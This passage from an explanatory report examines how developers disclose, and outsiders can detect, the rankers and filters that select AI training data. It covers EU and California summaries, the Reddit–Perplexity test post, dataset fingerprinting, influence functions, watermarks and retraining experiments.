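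The lab had graded 64 of the summaries, and 27 of them scored below C for usefulness. All six A grades for transparency went to European developers, such as the Swiss AI Initiative and the French company Pleias. Microsoft's Phi-4 document got the lowest marks. Its response on whether Microsoft had trained the model on public data was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

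The grades are based on the template's fields, so a good grade doesn't mean a reader can identify the rankers. They also favor developers with little to disclose. For example, Bria AI got high marks for an image model trained only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example from a large company, with a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. OpenAI names its own crawler, GPTBot, and lists Common Crawl as a source, but doesn't specify which of Common Crawl's crawls it used. The template calls for a list of the most relevant domains, but OpenAI gives only kinds of site, such as "region-specific portals". OpenAI says it filtered the data for quality, but doesn't name a filter or a cutoff.

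OpenAI is more specific about a few parts of GPT-6 Astra's training. It used a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which websites to exclude. It trained on data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex where users' settings allowed it. It also generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed "specialized internal and third-party models". It does not say which models judged or selected the training examples.

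Other large developers are no more precise about websites. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had listed the sites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* notes that there is no official registry of summaries and no outside audit of the answers.

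The Californian documents are shorter. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five paragraphs and names no dataset. OpenAI says only that it processes the data using "a variety of techniques". It also says it began collecting data around 2018, but in its EU summary it dates its crawled data from about March 2013. Both could be true if the earlier pages came from somebody else's crawl, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document.

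In its disclosure, Anthropic gives the size of its training data as "billions of tokens". Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Even so, Johnston considers Anthropic's document the longest and, in many respects, the most detailed of those from the leading companies.

### Objections to disclosing more

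xAI's main objection is that AB 2013 would destroy trade secrets. In its lawsuit, it argued that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. California's legislature had already made a concession on this point by replacing a required description of each dataset with the high-level summary. The law firm ECJ takes this as recognition that a developer's choice of datasets may itself be proprietary.

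The court accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described its own too vaguely, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The Knight Institute argued in its brief to the appeals court, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that people need this information to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

The objection is stronger for some details than for others. A filter's internal weights or the exact mix of sources could help a competitor, but knowing which month's Common Crawl a developer used probably wouldn't help much. Some companies publish their filters voluntarily, as Nvidia did with the classifiers for its Nemotron data.

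Gaps in old records are easier to justify than gaps in new ones, because recording information during collection takes little work, while reconstructing it later is much harder. The EU lets developers of models released before August 2025 omit information that would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they say so and justify it. Researchers had to search a chat server for the origins of LAION's aesthetic predictor. Storing records from the start takes little space. The Tiny Images metadata takes up 768 bytes per image, and at that size, records for ten billion items would fit on one large hard drive.

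The larger risk may be legal, because a precise list of sources could become evidence in a copyright case. In August, the AI Accountability Lab noted that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

A published filter is also easier to game. Marketers already track Common Crawl's link scores, and rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style was enough to get some of them past a quality classifier's cutoff. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the dataset's record after collection ends and changing the filter before the next round. This helps less if the developer keeps the same ranker for years, as Common Crawl has.

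### A minimal record for one item

A researcher who collects images from a search engine can record most of what a reader needs in a few lines, as in this invented example for one picture in a "lemon" category.

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | "lemon" | The query supplied the label |
| Engine | Name of the image search, signed out, safe search on | Engines and settings give different results |
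| Date | March 14, 2026, 09:20 UTC | The engine's ranking changes over time |
| Locale | English, from an address in Ireland | Results can depend on language and location |
| Rank | 37 of 1,000 results | Shows how strongly the engine favored the picture |
| Cutoff | Filter score of at least 0.28; this picture scored 0.31 | Shows how close the picture came to rejection |
| Filter version | Caption-matching filter, version 3 | Lets others run the same filter again |
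| Rejected items | 600 rejected; 20 chosen at random and saved with their ranks and scores | Shows what the filter removed |

The last field lets a reader estimate the filter's effect. Suppose 280 of the 400 accepted pictures are studio shots, compared with 6 of the 20 saved rejects. That suggests about 180 studio shots among all 600 rejects. The filter therefore accepted 280 of roughly 460 studio shots, or 61%, but only 120 of roughly 540 other pictures, or 22%. A developer needs these selection probabilities to reweight the data. Twenty rejects give only a rough estimate, but saving 20 from each of 1,000 searches would provide 20,000 rejects.

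The record can't include pictures that the search engine never returned. To look for them, someone could send the same query to another engine from the same locale, preferably soon after the recorded date, before the results change.

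## Can a hidden ranking be detected from the data or the model?

Few datasets come with a record as complete as the one for the lemon picture. Without such a record, researchers have to look for signs of the ranking in the dataset or in a model trained on it. The tests differ mainly in what the tester must already have, such as the rejected items, the training text or a secret marker.

### Comparing the dataset with its candidate pool

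Suppose 4% of the posts in a dataset are outrage posts, compared with 2% of the pool they came from. The logarithm of the ratio between these shares estimates the ranker's preference:

log(0.04 / 0.02) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

A value of zero means no preference, and a negative value means the ranker selected against outrage. The ratio of 2 also equals the admission rate for outrage posts divided by the overall admission rate, by the reweighting formula given earlier. If the ranker admitted 10% of all posts, it admitted 20% of the outrage posts and about 9.8% of the others.

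As with Google's pictures of doctors, the dataset alone can't provide this number. If outrage posts made up 8% of the pool instead of 2%, the same dataset would mean the ranker had admitted them at half the average rate.

The tester also has to compare against the right pool. Suppose an earlier filter cut outrage posts from 8% to 2% of the pool, and this ranker then doubled their share to 4%. The ranker favored outrage posts, even though the two stages together halved their share. Log ratios from successive stages add up (−1.39 + 0.69 ≈ −0.69), so a tester with samples from every stage can separate their effects.

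With 10,000 posts from the dataset and 10,000 from the pool, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 2.4. With 100 of each, it runs from about 0.4 to 11, which is too wide to be useful. In their audit of LAION's aesthetic predictor, Taylor and colleagues found the same value, −0.95, for words referring to White people and words referring to Latino people, but the first was based on 9,617 high-scoring images and the second on 26.

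*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) applied the method to C4, a text dataset drawn from Common Crawl. C4's makers had removed pages that contained any word on a list of "bad words". This blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people. The auditors could test this because they also had the removed pages.

A log ratio doesn't show what causes the preference. If outrage posts tend to be short, a ranker that favors short posts will admit more outrage posts. Comparing posts of equal length rules out that explanation but not others. A tester who can run the ranker can better test a feature's effect by changing only that feature of an item and scoring it again, as Xu did with skin tone in photographs.

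### Recognizing a dataset's fingerprint

A tester without the pool may still be able to recognize a known dataset by its typical content and style. Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model to identify which dataset a text came from, using 160 million tokens from each dataset, and tested it on 8,192 new texts from each. The model distinguished C4 from FineWeb, the parent collection of FineWeb-Edu, about 88% of the time. Two machine-learning researchers who had studied examples were right 63% of the time.

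Much of this signal comes from formatting, which depends on the software that extracts text from web pages. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts with as little formatting as possible, accuracy fell to 66%.

Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu comes closer to isolating a ranker, and it shows that a strict quality filter leaves a clear trace. FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that an educational classifier scored highly, so selection is almost the only difference between the two. A separate classifier that had to identify whether a text came from FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu or DCLM was right 85.2% of the time. Even if it recognized every DCLM text, it must have been right on at least about 78% of the other texts, where guessing between the two FineWeb datasets would give 50%.

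The trace is also almost as strong after training. When three published models generated text from a single starting token, a classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.2% of their texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.8% of the original texts.

Mild rankings are much harder to recognize. Mansour and Heckel acknowledge that the method works poorly when two datasets contain the same sources in different proportions, which is what a ranker with a slight preference produces. If outrage posts make up 2% of one dataset and 4% of another, and nothing else differs, even the best possible classifier would correctly identify which dataset a single post came from only 51% of the time. A tester would then do better to compare proportions across thousands of texts than to classify them one by one.

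The classifier can also attribute text only to datasets it was trained to recognize. When the researchers tested a model trained on Common Crawl and three other sources, the classifier attributed some of the model's output to C4, a subset of Common Crawl that wasn't a separate source for that model.

Commercial chatbots tend to answer a single token with a greeting, so testing them requires a different procedure. Mansour and Heckel gave several chatbots the same requests from OpenHermes, the instruction collection that also helped define good text for DCLM. Their small classifier could barely tell GPT-4o's answers from DeepSeek-V3's, getting 48.7% wrong, and a much larger one still got 30% wrong. The two chatbots were easier to tell apart on requests from two other collections, so Mansour and Heckel suspect that DeepSeek trained on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes.

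To check that such training could have this effect, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers. The larger classifier's accuracy at telling Qwen from GPT-4o fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. This makes the suspicion plausible, but two models could also resemble each other because they learned from the same third source. The method is also meant to detect a teacher that wrote training text. If GPT-4o had only chosen among other models' answers, its style might not appear.

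### Tracing an output to training documents

*Training-data attribution* starts from something a model wrote and looks for the training examples responsible. *Influence functions* estimate how the model's loss (its error) on an output y would change if a training example z counted slightly more:

influence(z, y) = −∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L measures how much the loss on that item changes when each of the model's weights changes slightly. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, accounts for how the rest of the data constrains the weights. A negative result means z helps the model produce y.

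Suppose a model with a single weight predicts 5 for every number, because 5 is the average of its 100 training numbers, and its loss is half the squared error. Then H is 1, and the influence of the training number 9 on the test number 7 is −(5 − 7) × (5 − 9) = −8. The predicted increase in the loss on 7 from removing the 9 is therefore 8/100, or 0.08. The actual increase, found by recalculating the average without the 9, is 0.082.

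Large models have too many parameters for H to be calculated exactly, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). MAGIC, a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom, predicts the effect of removing examples much more accurately than earlier methods. But it works backward through the whole training run, so the tester must be able to repeat that run.

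Text matching is simpler. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo models, finds passages in an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the phrase elsewhere or put it together itself.

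Both methods identify documents, but not the ranking used to select them. A page would have the same influence whether a search engine had ranked it first or a librarian had picked it by hand. A tester could look up the matched pages' link scores, but would need to compare them with scores for the training data as a whole. If 80% of the matched pages come from highly central sites, that means little when 80% of the training data does too.

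A tester who also had the rejected pages could learn more about a ranker from influence functions, because the formula works even for text the model never trained on. The tester could roughly forecast the effect of switching rankers by adding up the influence of the rejected pages that the new ranker would have admitted, then subtracting the influence of the kept pages it would have dropped. The forecast is least reliable for strict filters, because the formula assumes a small change to the data.

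### Planting a marker in advance

A text generator can mark its output with a *watermark*. In a common design, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and slightly favors green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green words. A model trained on this text also favors green words, but more weakly. If 51% of its words are green over 100,000 words, that is 1,000 more than expected by chance, or about six standard deviations.

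*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's weights can reveal whether it was trained on watermarked text. When only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, the test detected it with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. The watermark resembles the traces in subliminal learning, but it is added deliberately and the tester knows in advance what to look for. It identifies only the system that wrote the text, because a judge or search engine that selects other people's text adds no watermark to it.

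A search engine could mark its ranking instead. Suppose it has 10,000 pairs of pages with nearly equal scores and decides by secret coin toss which page in each pair appears higher. Someone who collected one page from each pair without using the engine would match about 5,000 of the tosses, give or take 100. A dataset that matched 5,500 would almost certainly have come from the engine's results. The Bing sting was a cruder version of this method, because Google's staff chose which page came first.

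### Reddit's test post

Reddit's marker was the test post mentioned earlier, which it says only Google's crawler could reach. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed on October 22 against Perplexity and the scraping companies SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, argues that the post could have reached Perplexity's answers only if Perplexity or its co-defendants had scraped Google's results pages.

The allegation concerns retrieval rather than training. According to the complaint, Perplexity stores text from sources such as Reddit in a database and gives it to another company's language model, which uses it to answer questions. A new post can therefore appear in an answer without changing the model. Perplexity told Reddit in 2024 that it did not train AI models on Reddit content.

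The defendants' first replies did not address the test post. According to Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025), Perplexity said it would fight for people's right to "freely and fairly access public knowledge", SerpApi disagreed with the allegations, and Oxylabs said Reddit had never contacted it. Perplexity later asked the judge to release it from the case, arguing that Reddit's scraping allegations concerned only the other companies, as Law360's *Reddit, Inc. v. SerpApi LLC et al* reported.

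According to Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026), Perplexity argued that the test shows only that it "received" the post from one of the other defendants. By this account, Perplexity disputed who took the post from Google without disputing that it came from there. This isn't an admission, because a defendant filing a motion to dismiss argues that a claim fails even if the alleged facts are true.

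On July 31, 2026, the court dismissed three claims, including unfair competition, but let most of the case proceed. It found plausible the claim that the defendants had bypassed SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated searches, according to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so this court has not decided whether the test post shows what Reddit claims.

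SerpApi denied the remaining claims on August 28 and filed antitrust counterclaims (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). SerpApi alleges that since July 2024, Reddit has sent Google a robots.txt file (a site's instructions to crawlers) that permits crawling, and sent everyone else one that forbids it. The case was still active in mid-November, by which time Perplexity had given up trying to hire Proskauer Rose, a law firm that had once represented Reddit (Law360, *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*).

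The counterclaims raise the question of whether Reddit actually blocked every crawler except Google's. The test works only if it did, and robots.txt alone isn't enough because a crawler can ignore it. In its one-paragraph description of the test, Reddit doesn't explain how it blocked the others or how many questions it put to Perplexity. Google's page-testing tool can also show what Google's crawler receives, and Rijo reports that a consultancy used it in 2024 to read Reddit's special robots.txt file. It's unlikely that anyone reached the test post this way, since they would have needed its address.

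Even if Reddit is right on every point, the test shows only that the post passed through Google. It can't show whether Google's ranking mattered, because the post might have reached Perplexity just as easily from tenth place as from first. Reddit could have tested this with many posts at different positions.

### Retraining with a different ranker

The most direct test is to train the same model twice, on data that two different rankers chose from the same pool, with the same amount of text and the same training settings. A third run, on a random selection, shows the effect of training without a ranker. Yu, Liu and Xiong's crawling experiment followed this plan.

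For each of seven datasets, Mansour and Heckel trained a model with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens. Comparing the FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models comes close to isolating the effect of the educational classifier. The table shows the two models' *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

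| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb | 34.4 | 45.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| Good and featured Wikipedia articles | 44.6 | 45.4 |
| Varied sources, including Twitter, Reddit and code | 54.3 | 66.3 |

The filter made the model better at predicting educational pages and worse at predicting the general web. It didn't help with Wikipedia articles, and it raised perplexity on the varied sources by 22%. These figures measure how well the model predicts text, so they don't show what advice it would give.

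Such experiments take little compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so each of these models needed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that sustains 200 trillion operations a second would train one in a little over four hours. The same chip would take almost 17 years to train the 7-billion-parameter DCLM model on its 2.5 trillion tokens.

Fine-tuning an existing model can take even less compute. Xing and colleagues used about 1.2 million tokens for each set of tweets, though they needed further runs to separate the effect of popularity from that of length.

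Document length can affect the comparison even when only the ranker changes. The average FineWeb-Edu document has 1,059 tokens, compared with 700 for FineWeb. If each model is trained on 3.2 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model gets about 3 million documents and the FineWeb model about 4.6 million. If the experimenter equalizes the number of documents instead, the FineWeb-Edu model gets more text. Both choices are acceptable, but they measure slightly different things.

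Comparing one pair of models is also rarely enough, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Suppose scores from such runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and switching rankers changes the average by 2 points. With one run per ranker, the difference has a standard error of 2.1 points, so chance could easily hide the effect. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to about 0.7.

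Retraining measures the ranker's total effect but doesn't show which of its preferences caused that effect. A small model may also respond differently from a large one, and an experiment with a substitute ranker doesn't show which ranker a company used.

### Who can run each test?

| Test | What the tester needs | Can an outsider run it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log ratio | The dataset and a random sample of its pool | Only if both are available |
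| Fingerprint | Samples of the suspected datasets and enough model output | Yes, for public datasets |
| Influence functions | The model's weights and the training data | Only for fully open models |
| Text matching | The training text and the model's output | Only if the training text is public |
| Planted marker | A marker placed before collection, its key, and access to the dataset or model | Yes, if the outsider supplied the marked items |
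| Retraining | The pool, both rankers and computing power | Yes, with small models and public data |

If a commercial model's training data is undisclosed, outsiders can look only for fingerprints and for markers they planted before the developer collected the data. Neither method can identify an unknown quality filter or measure its effect on the finished model. The developer could compare its filter with random selection within a day using small models, but only if it had kept a sample of the rejected pages.
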